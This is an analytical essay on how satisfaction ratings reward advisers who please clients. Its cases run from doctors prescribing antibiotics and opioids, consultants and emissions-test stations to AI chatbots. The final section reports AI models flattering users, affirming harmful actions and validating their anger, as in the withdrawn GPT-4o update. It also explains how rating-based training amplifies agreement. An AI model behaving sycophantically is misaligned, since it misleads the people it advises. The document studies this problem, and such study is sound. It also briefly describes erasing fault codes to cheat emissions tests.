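After adjustment for the diagnosis, the length of the visit and other differences, an antibiotic prescription multiplied the odds of a five-star rating by about 2.6, and a prescription for another drug multiplied them by about 1.5. Patients therefore seem to value getting any drug, and to value an antibiotic more. They also gave higher ratings when the doctor diagnosed bronchitis rather than a cold. The researchers suggest that a more serious name for the illness makes patients feel believed. If so, a doctor can please patients through the choice of diagnosis, without prescribing anything.

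Kambam and colleagues doubt that differences this small matter when nearly every visit gets five stars. They probably don't matter to the patient, but they might to a company that ranks its doctors. The typical clinician in their study had 172 visits in the year, and patients would have rated about 120 of them if he received ratings at the average rate. At the rates in the table, he would get about nine ratings below five stars if he never prescribed anything and about three if he always prescribed an antibiotic. A manager is likely to notice one-star ratings first, and these were about 17 times as common after a visit without a prescription as after one with an antibiotic.

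The reward for prescribing also seems to depend on whether the patient wanted the drug. In *Are Patient Views about Antibiotics Related to Clinician Perceptions, Management and Outcome?*, a study of people with a cough in several countries, 95% were satisfied with the visit. Overall, getting an antibiotic made no difference to satisfaction. Only patients who had hoped for one were less satisfied without it, and their odds of being satisfied were about 60% lower.

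There is fairly good evidence that patients give higher satisfaction scores when they are prescribed antibiotics. The increase is modest, and the cough study suggests it comes from patients who wanted the drug. None of these studies assigned prescriptions at random, but the result recurs in different settings, including one where a competent doctor would have refused antibiotics to nearly everyone.

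### Opioids

Patient satisfaction is harder to interpret with opioids, because the drug may relieve a patient's pain, harm him or do both. Jerant and colleagues studied 69,985 American adults surveyed between 2005 and 2015. They counted people as highly satisfied if their ratings fell in roughly the top quarter, and estimated the share who were highly satisfied at each level of opioid use. One choice in the analysis determined whether opioids seemed to raise or lower satisfaction.

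| Opioid prescriptions in the year | Highly satisfied, adjusted for age, income and similar traits | Highly satisfied, adjusted for health as well |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.1% | 25.2% |
| 1 to 5 | 22.9% | 25.3% |
| 6 or more | 20.0% | 32.2% |

People in poor health tend to be less satisfied with their care and are more likely to take opioids. Without an adjustment for health, opioid users therefore appear dissatisfied. Among people in similar health, the heaviest users were the most satisfied. Jerant and colleagues cite two earlier studies of people with joint, bone or muscle conditions that suggest the same pattern.

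Several explanations remain. Patients may give higher ratings because they got the prescription, or those on long-term opioids may have closer relationships with their doctors because they see them often. Some patients may be good at dealing with doctors, which would make them both more satisfied and more likely to get the drug. The survey measured health, opioid use and satisfaction over much the same period, so it can't show which came first.

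A study of dose reductions is more relevant to a doctor deciding whether to cut a prescription. Sharp and colleagues examined 2,492 visits to Kaiser by patients who had taken high doses of opioids for non-cancer pain for at least six months. After 29% of the visits, the patient's dose fell below a level that guidelines treat as risky. Patients gave a favourable score to 86.4% of those visits and to 89.9% of the others. After adjustment, the odds of an unfavourable score were 1.31 times as high when the dose fell, with a 95% interval from 1.00 to 1.73.

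Sharp and colleagues concluded that cutting the dose was not associated with lower satisfaction, because the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.051). That conclusion is too strong, since the data fit a 73% increase in the odds of a bad score just as well as they fit no effect. A fairer conclusion would be that any penalty is small in absolute terms, at about one extra unfavourable score for every 29 visits.

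The same paper reports that the penalty appeared when patients saw an unfamiliar doctor (odds ratio 1.50) but not when they saw their own (1.16). However, the two confidence intervals overlap widely, and a direct test found no evidence that the effect differed between the two kinds of visit (P = 0.358), although it is plausible that a patient accepts a lower dose more easily from a doctor he knows. The researchers also couldn't tell why each dose fell. Some patients may have asked for the reduction themselves, and their ratings would be weak evidence of how they would react to a refusal.

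Other comparisons have found no link between prescribing and satisfaction. Sharp and colleagues cite research in emergency departments in which Press Ganey scores were unrelated to whether staff gave pain drugs. Jerant and colleagues cite a study of primary care in which patients of doctors who prescribed many opioids were no happier with their pain treatment than patients of doctors who prescribed few. These results are consistent with the finding about denied requests because most patients never ask for an opioid. A doctor could lose some goodwill with each refusal and still have about the same average score as his colleagues. The opioid studies therefore give doctors some reason to expect a lower rating from a patient they refuse, but little reason to worry about their overall score.

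### What doctors believe

Many doctors worry about their scores. Kambam and colleagues cite surveys in which clinicians gave the risk of a poor rating as one reason for prescribing unnecessary antibiotics. Jerant and colleagues cite others in which clinicians said that bonuses tied to patient satisfaction sometimes lead to unnecessary opioid prescriptions. This is the best supported of the three claims, because it is about what doctors think, which they can report directly.

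Clinicians are not very good at telling what patients think. In the cough study, they judged correctly in 89% of cases whether the patient was satisfied. Because 95% of patients were satisfied and clinicians guessed "satisfied" 93% of the time, random guesses in those proportions would also have been right about 89% of the time.

Yet doctors act on such impressions. The odds of a prescription were about 12 times as high when the clinician thought the patient wanted an antibiotic, but only about 2.5 times as high when the patient actually hoped for one. Patients who asked for one outright were no more likely to get it. Some clinicians may have decided to prescribe first and concluded afterwards that the patient wanted it, which would inflate the first figure. Still, a doctor who misreads patients can give bad advice to please people who would have been content without it.

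The share of patients who want antibiotics is uncertain. *Antibiotic use for acute respiratory tract infections (ARTI) in primary care*, a review, found estimates from 10% to 74%. The highest came from surveys of parents in Greece and Palestine whose children were not ill at the time. The lowest came from patients in China who had gone to a doctor with symptoms, most of whom wanted relief or were worried about how serious the illness was. The doctors in rural Shandong gave a quite different account, and doctors' assumptions about patients may explain part of the difference.

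### Does the score change what doctors prescribe?

This claim matters most to anyone who sets a bonus, but it has the thinnest evidence. Fenton and colleagues cite a study in which doctors whose pay depended more on patient satisfaction were more likely to order optional services, such as advanced scans for new back pain. But employers who pay for satisfaction may differ in other ways, such as owning more scanners or competing harder for patients.

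There is better evidence that doctors respond to patients' wishes. Fenton and colleagues also cite a randomised trial in which patients' requests for advertised antidepressants strongly influenced prescribing. The trial doesn't show that doctors go along with requests for the sake of a rating, since a doctor who isn't rated may still want to avoid an argument or a complaint.

A fall in opioid prescribing after Medicare removed the pain questions, when hospitals no longer gained from good answers, would not be enough to show that the questions had encouraged prescribing. In 2016, the year Medicare announced the change, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published new guidance on opioids, and the Surgeon General wrote to every doctor in the country asking for restraint. Either could have contributed to a fall in prescribing. The questions also applied to hospital stays, whereas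 much long-term opioid use begins or continues in clinics.

No one knows how many prescriptions a satisfaction bonus adds. A large employer could find out by introducing the bonus in some clinics before others, in random order, and comparing prescriptions for colds. Until someone does that, it is reasonable to treat such a bonus as a risk, because patients do reward some prescriptions and doctors think patients reward more of them.

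### Explaining a refusal

RAND argues that patients care more about how well a doctor communicates than about whether he offers a particular treatment. If so, a doctor could refuse a treatment without lowering his satisfaction score, provided he explained himself well. Data from Included Health give this some support. Its clinicians' antibiotic prescribing rates were almost 75% lower for colds and 50% lower for bronchitis than published telemedicine rates, while more than 95% of rated visits got five stars.

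But the company did not run a trial, so its training may not have caused the difference. Its patients may also have expected less than those in older studies. Kambam and colleagues counted only colds and bronchitis, so they would have missed any doctor who wrote "sinusitis" in the record to justify an antibiotic. Other researchers have found this habit where employers discourage prescribing.

Spending more time with patients seems to improve ratings less than one would hope. Each extra minute multiplied the odds of five stars by 1.03, whether or not the patient got a prescription. Taken literally, that means a clinician would have to talk for about 32 minutes longer to make up for withholding an antibiotic, when the average visit lasted nine. What the clinician says surely matters more than how long the visit lasts, but the researchers had no record of what was said. Still, a busy clinician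 who is told simply to spend longer explaining is being asked to do something that takes much more time than writing a prescription.

Randomised trials have mostly tested a compromise, the delayed prescription, which the patient uses only if he doesn't get better. *Systematic review of patient-oriented interventions to reduce unnecessary use of antibiotics* reports mixed effects on satisfaction:

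- In two British trials patients were less satisfied with a delayed prescription than those in the comparison group, though only one of the differences was statistically significant.
- In a trial in New Zealand they were somewhat more satisfied, but the difference could have been chance.
- In a Spanish trial satisfaction did not differ significantly between delayed and immediate prescriptions.

Only one trial in the review, also British, gave patients a booklet and measured their satisfaction. Satisfaction was slightly lower with the booklet, but again the difference could have been due to chance. A doctor who prescribes less can therefore often keep patients satisfied, but an employer who ranks doctors on small differences in ratings may still penalise the doctor for it.

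### How to check a score

Anyone who plans to use a satisfaction score, whether to rank doctors, pay financial planners or train an AI model, can first check it for the same weaknesses.

Evaluators should first compare the score with results that clients can't easily judge, such as how often a doctor prescribes antibiotics for colds. The comparison needs to adjust for differences between clients, but it is worth running without the adjustment too. Jerant and colleagues' result changed direction when they adjusted for patients' health. A conclusion that depends so heavily on one adjustment needs support from another kind of evidence.

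A satisfaction score can correlate well with quality overall and still reward bad prescribing, because refusals are rare and an average hides them. Suppose that one visit in ten involves a request that a competent doctor would refuse, and that two doctors each get five stars on 96% of their other visits. The first doctor grants the bad requests and gets five stars on 96% of those visits too. The second refuses them and gets five stars on 80%. Their overall scores are 96% and 94.4%, so an employer who ranks doctors by score will rank the worse doctor higher. To detect this, someone has to pick out the visits where sound advice was unwelcome and compare the ratings of advisers who gave it with the ratings of those who gave in. If those who gave in are rated higher, the score rewards pleasing clients, however well it tracks quality elsewhere.

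The last check is to see who never gave a rating. Only about 18% of the patients Kaiser surveyed replied. Sharp and colleagues thought that unhappy patients would be more likely to answer, which would make dose reductions look worse than they were. At Included Health, the bias may have been in the opposite direction. About 30% of visits had no rating, and patients who left without a prescription were somewhat less likely to give one. The reply rate also leaves out anyone who stopped coming. A patient who moves to a more obliging doctor after a refusal may never be surveyed about the first one again, and losing him can raise the first doctor's average. An employer can learn something about these people by telephoning a random sample of those who didn't reply, and by counting how many clients leave in the months after an adviser turns them down.

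## Checking what the client is buying: consultants and opinions for hire

A patient who asks for an antibiotic usually believes it will help him. An executive who hires consultants may know his business better than they do and may already have decided what to do. He can still have good reason to pay for their opinion, because other people will see it.

### Advice, support and certificates

Suppose a company owns an ageing factory. If the chief executive does not know whether to close it and asks consultants, he is buying advice. If he has already decided to close it and needs a report to win over the board, he is buying support. If he wants to borrow against the land and the bank insists on a valuation, he is buying a certificate, a document that other people require before they will deal with him.

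One way to tell these purchases apart is to ask how much the client would value the opposite answer. An executive who wants advice should value a report against closure as much as one in favour, since either could save him from a mistake, but an executive who wants support has no use for a report that contradicts him. A client who needs a valuation for a bank may be worse off with a low one than with none, because the bank will see it. Contracts often mix these purposes, as when an executive who leans towards closure wants both a check on his reasoning and something to show the board.

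Swiss doctors had fewer operations themselves, which suggests that a client's own expertise protects him when he wants advice. But it doesn't keep the adviser honest when the client wants support or a certificate, because the client already knows which answer he wants, and a wrong answer would mislead others rather than him.

### Do consultants mostly supply support?

Scholars of organisations have argued since at least the 1990s that managers hire consultants to legitimise decisions they have already made. In *The Big Con* (2023), Mazzucato and Collington extend the argument to governments and say that consultancies' influence comes partly from an illusion of objectivity. According to Radanović's (2024) review, the book also claims that reliance on consultants weakens corporate and political accountability. A minister who can point to an outside report has less need to defend the decision.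 Frances Cairncross notes in the *Literary Review* that the book also complains that consultants escape blame for failures but make money from successes. If that is right, consultants risk little by telling clients what they want to hear.

*What Does Consulting Do?* (2025), by Bijnens, Jäger and Schoefer, surveyed 70 academics who study management and productivity and 37 current or former consultants. It asked whether consultants mainly help managers carry out tough decisions by reducing resistance and lending legitimacy to choices the managers would like to make anyway. Of the academics, 64% agreed and 20% disagreed. Of the consultants, 52% agreed, although 79% also thought that consultants raise productivity and help firms grow. One consultant wrote that clients use the work to reach agreed conclusions faster and "sell them more convincingly to stakeholders".

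These are opinions about a fairly weak claim. A consultant can lend legitimacy to a closure because he has studied the factory and honestly thinks it should close. An executive can also get the answer he wants by choosing a firm known to favour closures, without anyone distorting their advice.

### Do consultants improve firms?

The strongest evidence in the consultants' favour comes from India. In 2008 Bloom and his co-authors hired an international consultancy to work with 17 textile firms near Mumbai, which averaged about 270 employees. They randomly assigned the firms to a treatment group and a control group. Consultants spent a month diagnosing problems at plants in both groups and gave each plant recommendations. Only the treatment plants then got four months of help adopting 38 standard practices, such as recording defects by type and reviewing the records daily.

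*Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018) reports that treatment plants adopted an extra 38% of the practices, against 12% for the comparison plants, which got only the diagnosis. The treatment plants' output rose by 9.4% relative to the comparison plants and their productivity by 16.6%, which the researchers estimated was worth about $325,000 a year in profit for each plant. Defects fell by roughly half, according to J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*. When the researchers returned in 2017, the treatment plants had dropped some of the practices, but their adoption rate was still about 20 percentage points higher than that of the comparison plants.

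Seventeen firms is a small sample, but a second randomised trial, in Mexico, had a similar result. Kellogg Insight's *What a Difference a Year with a Consultant Makes* reports that 80 firms received consultants and 282 did not. After a year, productivity and return on assets had risen at the firms offered consultants, relative to the rest.

The Indian trial shows that consultants can know things their clients do not. It is much weaker evidence on whether consultants bend their findings to please clients, because its design removed most of the temptation. The researchers chose and paid the consultants, and the factory directors had no decision to justify. Many directors doubted the advice, and the consultants had to win them over by starting with easy changes in one part of the factory.

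Bijnens and his co-authors studied clients who had chosen and paid for their own consultants. Belgian firms must report their sales to each business customer for value-added tax, and the researchers used these records from 2002 to 2023 to identify who had paid the ten largest strategy consultancies. They followed 296 firms through their first large engagement, which cost an average of about €600,000 in the first year. They compared each group of clients with a weighted average of firms that had never used these consultancies, choosing the weights so that the two had followed parallel trends over the previous four years.

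In the five years from the start of the engagement, value added per worker was 3.6% higher than in the comparison firms, with a 95% interval from roughly zero to 7%. Wages were 2.7% higher. The number of employees fell by about 2.5%, though that could be chance. Bijnens and colleagues conclude that consulting looks more like a way of raising productivity than of shifting money from workers to owners. They also warn that firms choose when to hire consultants, so whatever prompted the decision may explain some of the difference. The comparison leaves out firms that did not survive the full period, which may make the results look better than they are.

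We could not tell from even a solid gain in productivity whether the clients had bought advice or support. Suppose a manager has correctly decided to reorganise his company, but his colleagues are blocking him. A report that only repeats his views could get the plan through, and productivity would rise as much as if the consultants had thought of the plan themselves. Such a report could also get a bad plan through, and productivity could rise on average even if many of the clients' plans were bad.

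In the Belgian records, fewer than 40% of the clients bought any consulting from these firms in the year after the engagement began, and about 20% did the year after that. Consultants therefore have less repeat business to gain by pleasing one company than a family doctor has by pleasing one patient. But an executive who liked the work may still hire the same firm in his next job or recommend it to others.

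There is therefore very little direct evidence that consultants adjust their findings to please clients. Consultancies rarely disclose who their clients are, let alone what they told them. An audit study like the Boston visits would answer much of the question, though consultants' fees would make it expensive. Researchers could give several consultancies the same accounts for a struggling factory, let half of them learn that the chief executive hopes to close it and the other half that he hopes to keep it, and compare the recommendations.

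### Passing cars in New York

It is easier to measure how often experts bend their judgments to please clients when they must give a pass or fail and the state records every result. Most American states that require emissions tests leave them to private garages, which also want the motorist's repair business. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed about 28 million tests that 11,423 stations in New York State carried out from 2007 to 2010.

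The state fixed the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations could not compete by charging less. Motorists whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the following year. A station that loses a customer loses much more than the test fee, since repairs and servicing for one popular model came to over $2,200 a year. The station could instead fail a sound car and sell the owner a repair, but the owner can have the car retested elsewhere, and the state grants a year's exemption to a car that still fails after $450 of repairs. Bennett and his co-authors judge that keeping the customer is worth far more than selling such a repair.

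A mechanic can cheat without touching the engine by erasing the fault codes stored in the car's computer just before the test. Erasing them also resets several "readiness indicators", which are set again only after the car has travelled some distance. A car with too many indicators unset fails. Cars from 1996 to 2000 are allowed two unset indicators and newer cars only one, so the trick works more easily on the older cars.

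For each station, the researchers counted the other stations within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks. They then estimated how much each additional competitor changed a car's chance of passing, after allowing for the car's make, model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood and year.

| Tests | Change in pass rate for each extra competitor nearby (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All stations | +0.09 |
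| Cars from 1996 to 2000 | +0.25 |
| Cars from 2001 onwards | About 0 |
| Established stations | +0.07 |
| Stations in their first year | +0.29 |
| Ordinary cars | +0.11 |
| Luxury cars | −0.06, which could be chance |

About 93% of cars passed, so an increase of 0.09 percentage points means that each extra competitor led a station to pass roughly one in 80 of the cars it would otherwise have failed. The first competitor had about three times the effect of the average one, and pass rates kept rising until a station had about five or six competitors.

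The contrast between older and newer cars is the best sign that stations were cheating, though it is not conclusive. Better service or more skilled mechanics in busy areas should have helped both. Older cars fail more often, so a lenient station has more failures to overlook among them. The results for luxury cars are also consistent with cheating, since their owners were less likely than others to change stations when there were alternatives nearby, so stations risked less by failing them.

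Bennett and colleagues also looked at 442 stations that organizations such as police departments, universities and utilities run for their own vehicles. These stations have no customers to lose, so nearby competitors should not affect their pass rates. But their pass rate fell by about 0.8 points for each station nearby. The absence of an increase supports Bennett and colleagues' explanation, as they say, but a fall that large suggests that fleet vehicles in areas with many stations differ from those elsewhere in ways the controls missed.

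New stations led the "race to the bottom" they describe only where competition was intense. A new station with no competitor nearby had a pass rate about one percentage point lower than an established one, and it would have needed more than four competitors within two blocks to become more lenient. Only about 6% of all stations had that many.

Inspectors did not need to take bribes for this to happen. They mostly earned an hourly wage, and undercover operations had found few bribes. Earlier research also found that inspectors who changed jobs adjusted to their new employer's pass rate, which suggests that leniency was the firm's policy. The effect of competition alone probably far understates how common leniency was, since even a station with no competitor within two blocks has some a short drive away. Earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York, mostly of an older tailpipe test, estimated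 that stations fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed.

### Appraisals, ratings and audits

Home appraisals offer a similar test. Before a bank lends money on a house, an appraiser certifies what it is worth, often knowing the price that the buyer and seller have agreed. A lower appraisal can stop the sale, which would disappoint the buyer, the seller, the estate agent and any loan officer who earns a bonus on the loan. The agreed price is itself good evidence of a home's value, so an appraisal close to it does not prove that the appraiser gave in to pressure. But if appraisers made only honest errors, about as many appraisals should fall slightly below the price as slightly above it. A researcher who found 5 below for every 95 at or above would have grounds for suspicion, and could check by having another appraiser value the same houses without knowing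 the price.

Companies that issue bonds usually pay the agencies that rate them, while investors rely on the ratings. Becker and Milbourn (2011), cited by Bennett and colleagues, found that ratings rose and became less accurate after a third agency entered the market. An issuer that can choose which rating to publish may also get an inflated one even if every agency is honest. Suppose each agency is equally likely to rate a bond one grade too high, correctly, or one grade too low, and the issuer publishes only the best rating it receives. The average error is zero with one agency, but the published rating is too high by an average of 0.44 of a grade with two agencies and 0.67 with three. Punishing dishonest ratings would not reduce this error, because no agency in the example is dishonest. Requiring issuers to publish every rating they obtain would bring the average error back to zero.

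An auditor tells investors and lenders whether a company's accounts are fair, and the company pays the fee. A company that expects criticism can look for a more accommodating auditor, which accountants call audit shopping. Audit shopping is harder to measure than lenient car inspections, because auditing involves more judgment and companies also change auditors for innocent reasons, such as a merger or a high fee. Nobody sees the opinion that the dismissed auditor would have given the following year, so researchers have to estimate it from how auditors treated similar companies. The threat of dismissal alone may also soften an opinion, leaving no change of auditor to study.

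### When the client is not the victim

Most remedies rely on the client to complain, as a saver might after losing money on an overpriced fund. A motorist whose dirty car passes its emissions test has no reason to complain, because he benefits and the harm falls on people who breathe the exhaust, including children with asthma.

Motorists already know that the garage wants to keep their business, and are probably glad of it, so disclosure would change little. A duty of loyalty to the motorist would give the garage no reason to be stricter. Motorists will not sue over a false pass, and their neighbours could hardly trace an illness to one car. If the state asked motorists to rate garages, the most lenient ones would probably get the best ratings.

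Consultants hired to provide support fall in between. Their client is usually the company, but an executive chooses them and reads their drafts. A duty to the company could therefore help if the board could enforce it against consultants who slanted a report to suit the executive. It would not protect employees who lose their jobs because of the report, or citizens when the client is a government that wants support for its policy.

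Certificates need safeguards that do not depend on the client. The law can make certifiers answer to the people who rely on their opinions, reforms can take the choice of certifier away from the client, and inspectors can check the certifiers. New York's motor vehicle department carried out nearly 7,000 audits of testing stations in 2010, some of them undercover. These audits and complaints from the public led it to revoke 66 licences and suspend 109. Bennett and colleagues still found that competition made stations more lenient during those years.

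The state can also make the test harder to cheat. In laboratory work that Bennett and colleagues cite, researchers erased the fault codes of cars that should have failed. Half of the cars could then pass when the rules allowed two unset indicators, and a quarter could when the rules allowed one. In New York, competition had no detectable effect on the cars under the stricter limit.

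## Finding out whether AI advisers please, and whether users reward it

A garage that fails polluting cars in emissions tests loses customers, and a doctor who refuses to prescribe antibiotics may lose a bonus, but each can choose to accept the loss. Ratings affect an AI model more directly, because developers use them to shape how it answers.

### How training on ratings can teach agreement

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. That makes it fluent but not very helpful, so developers train it further on people's judgements. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has four steps:

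1. The model writes two answers to the same question.
2. A person picks the one he prefers.
3. After many such choices, the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer.
4. The developer adjusts the first model so that answers with a high predicted score become more likely.

Nobody has to want flattery for this to produce it. Suppose that raters pick the answer that agrees with the user 55% of the time and the one that contradicts him 45% of the time, because they can't tell which is right and agreement is pleasanter to read. The reward model learns this slight preference, and the fourth step can enlarge it. Developers usually add a penalty, β, that keeps the model from drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. If training runs to its optimum, it multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by

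(0.55 / 0.45)^(1/β)

With β at 0.1, the odds that the model agrees with users increase by a factor of about 7.4. A model that agreed half the time before this training would agree about 88% of the time after it, even though the raters were nearly indifferent.

These numbers are invented, and real raters also reward accuracy when they can check it. As with patients and antibiotics, the problem arises when raters can't judge the answer but have a preference about it. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this problem will keep recurring when models are trained to give personal advice. The results of such advice, such as regret or a mended friendship, appear weeks later and are hard to observe, so developers train on what they can collect within a single conversation. They present this as an argument and did not measure it.

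### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days, after users complained that it fawned over them. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on sycophancy* that, besides flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, each of which had looked like an improvement when OpenAI tested it separately. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

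Suppose, for example, that the primary signal scores a flattering answer two points below a candid one, and the thumbs data scores it three points above. If the thumbs data makes up 30% of the total, the candid answer scores half a point higher overall. If the developer raises that share to 50%, the flattering answer scores half a point higher, even though neither signal has become less accurate.

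OpenAI had a chance to notice this before the release. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, automated tests missed the problem, but some people who tried the model thought it seemed slightly "off". OpenAI had also run an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. The company went ahead because those users rated it well.

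This is good evidence that real users can reward a more sycophantic model, at least at first. It isn't conclusive, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent information, and users may have liked that. The explanation is also an early assessment by the company that made the mistake. The later complaints may mean that people who enjoy a flattering reply once tire of it, or that they came from different users than those who had pressed the button.

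In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with praise that users get sick of, but it will do less for advice whose faults they never discover. The patient in Shandong who recovered from his cold, for example, remained satisfied with the antibiotic.

### How often models take the user's side

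Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how common such agreement is, and what it does to people, in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which *Science* published in March 2026. They tested 11 models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen, on three collections of text:

- 3,027 requests for personal advice, each paired with a reply from a newspaper columnist or a Reddit user
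- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly, all of which the forum had judged to be the writer's fault
- 6,560 statements about doing something harmful, such as lying about when one had posted some documents.

For the advice requests and the harmful statements, the researchers used GPT-4o to sort the replies into those that explicitly approved of what the user had done or planned, those that explicitly disapproved, and those that did neither. They dropped the last group and calculated what share of the rest approved. Two trained students checked a sample and mostly agreed with the sorting.

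The headline result is that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, but the 49% must be in percentage points. In the preprint's detailed counts for the advice requests, humans approved in 39.1% of the replies that took a side, and the models in 77% to 94%, with an average of 87.4%. That is a gap of 48 percentage points, and it means the models approved more than twice as often as humans. If they had approved only 49% more often, their rate would have been about 58%.

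Most replies took no side, however, and the calculation leaves them out. If we put them back, the same counts look like this:

| Replies to requests for advice | Humans | Average of the 11 models |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly approved | 12% | 25% |
| Explicitly disapproved | 19% | 3% |
| Neither | 68% | 72% |

The models still approved about twice as often as the humans, but the difference in disapproval was larger. Roughly one human in five would have warned a user who was about to make a mistake, compared with one model in thirty. The humans were not necessarily right, since many were Reddit users whose comments had won the most votes, and a sharp rebuke may win votes more easily than a careful answer.

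The figures for the Reddit quarrels need more caution. The models sided with the writer in 51% of posts where the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The human rate is zero because only such posts were included. But Cheng and colleagues had restricted the models to one of two verdicts, so choosing at random would have sided with the writer 50% of the time. To show that the models are lenient and not just bad at judging quarrels, we would also need their verdicts on posts where the forum thought the writer was in the right. When the models could answer freely, they sided with the writer slightly more often, in 56% of the replies that took a side.

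The average on the harmful statements was 47%, but models ranged from 22% for Qwen to 71% for DeepSeek. Claude and Gemini approved in fewer than 30% of the replies that took a side, and GPT-4o in 67%. Models trained by broadly similar methods can therefore differ widely, which suggests that developers have some control over the result.

### What agreement did to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from Reddit and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the participant's behaviour as either reasonable and justified or unreasonable and unjustified, and to stay polite either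 way.

Afterwards, participants rated on a seven-point scale how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise or make amends. The table shows the average rating among those who got the agreeable reply minus the average among those who got the critical one.

| | Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral tone | Imagined quarrel, labelled AI or human | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
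| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Felt in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willing to make amends | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

People were harder to sway about their own lives than about an imagined quarrel, but one short chat still moved them by a point on a seven-point scale. Neither a warmer tone nor telling people that the reply came from an AI system rather than a person made a detectable difference to either judgement, although people trusted the reply less when they believed it came from an AI. Labelling advice as AI-generated may therefore make users more wary of it without reducing its influence on them.

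Participants also preferred the agreeable version, rating its replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. In both the first experiment and the live chat, they were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. Few seem to have noticed the bias. In written comments after the live chat, 7% of people who had talked to the agreeable chatbot described it as objective or fair, as did 8% of those who had talked to the critical one.

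The main weakness is that no participants talked to a neutral chatbot or went without one. Eight rounds with the critical version may have left some participants feeling more in the wrong than they did at the start, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from flattery and how much from criticism. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. For the live chats, they also chose conflicts in which either side might have a case, so some participants who felt more in the right may well have been right.

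The preference result has the same limit. It shows that people would rather return to a chatbot that always sides with them than to one that never does, but a sound adviser would side with them only some of the time.

### A comparison with no advice at all

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) did include decisions made without advice. In March 2026, the researchers recruited about 1,500 American adults and gave each of them ten tasks from a set of 30, such as deciding how much money to share with a stranger, how to divide savings between a safe account and a fund, or what tax someone owed. For each task, participants first said which way they were leaning. They were then randomly assigned to decide straight away, to talk for about three minutes to an ordinary chatbot first, or to talk to one with an extra instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning.

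The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic by the study's measure. Of the arguments it raised, 62% supported the user's leaning, and it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a given argument when the user already leaned that way. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the chatbot to push people further in the direction they already leaned.

Instead, the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap between people who leaned towards a higher number and people who leaned towards a lower one. Without a chat, the two groups ended up about one standard deviation apart (standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely choices are spread). The chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, with each group moving roughly 0.1 towards the other. On tasks with a correct answer, people who used the chatbot also made smaller errors.

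Conlon and Schwardmann think that the chatbot told people things they had overlooked, and that this outweighed its bias. The 38% of arguments that went against the user's leaning were probably the ones the user was least likely to have thought of. The results for the more sycophantic version fit this explanation. In that version, 77% of the arguments supported the user's leaning, and the narrowing almost disappeared. It also left people more certain that they had chosen well than the ordinary chatbot did, but improved their accuracy less.

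After each chat, participants rated the chatbot and said whether they wanted to use the same one in a later task, knowing there was a small chance the researchers would act on their choice. The more sycophantic version scored 0.07 points lower for usefulness on a five-point scale and 0.03 points lower for enjoyment. About 65% of participants wanted the same chatbot again. The extra sycophancy reduced that share by 1.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance, while using a newer model (GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o) raised it by 5.6 points, so these users cared more about the quality of the help than about flattery.

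### How both results can hold

The two teams could reach different conclusions and both be correct, because they compared different things. Cheng and colleagues compared an agreeable chatbot with one that condemned the user. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with no chatbot, and then with a more flattering one. Suppose users would rate a condemning chatbot 3 out of 5, an ordinary one 4 and a fawning one 3.9. The first team would conclude that people prefer agreement, and the second that people don't want more of it than an ordinary chatbot gives.

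The topics also differ. Someone estimating a tax bill lacks information that a model can supply, and loses nothing by changing his mind. But someone describing a quarrel with his sister is usually the chatbot's only source about what happened, and the advice concerns what sort of person he is. In the live chats, the agreeable chatbot raised the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its replies, so it did little to supply what the user had left out. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery may do more harm when the user's identity or self-image is involved. Their results give good reason to worry less about advice on savings or taxes, but much weaker reason to do so for advice on marriages.

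The effect of market pressure depends on how sycophantic models already are. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little reason to curb a behaviour that brings users back. Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found that every model favoured the user's leaning on average, with no significant trend since 2024. They suggest that companies may already have settled on about as much agreement as users like. If both are right, competition will leave chatbots' sycophancy near its present level, which is already well above that of human advisers.

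Neither team tested the change a developer would need to consider, which is replacing an ordinary model with a candid one that supports users when they are right and contradicts them when they are wrong. If users liked the candid model as much, sycophancy would be a mistake that developers could fix without losing users. If they liked it less, developers could lose a considerable number of them. Conlon and Schwardmann cite a figure of 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026, so a 1% loss would be 9 million people.

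### Complaints and habits outside the laboratory

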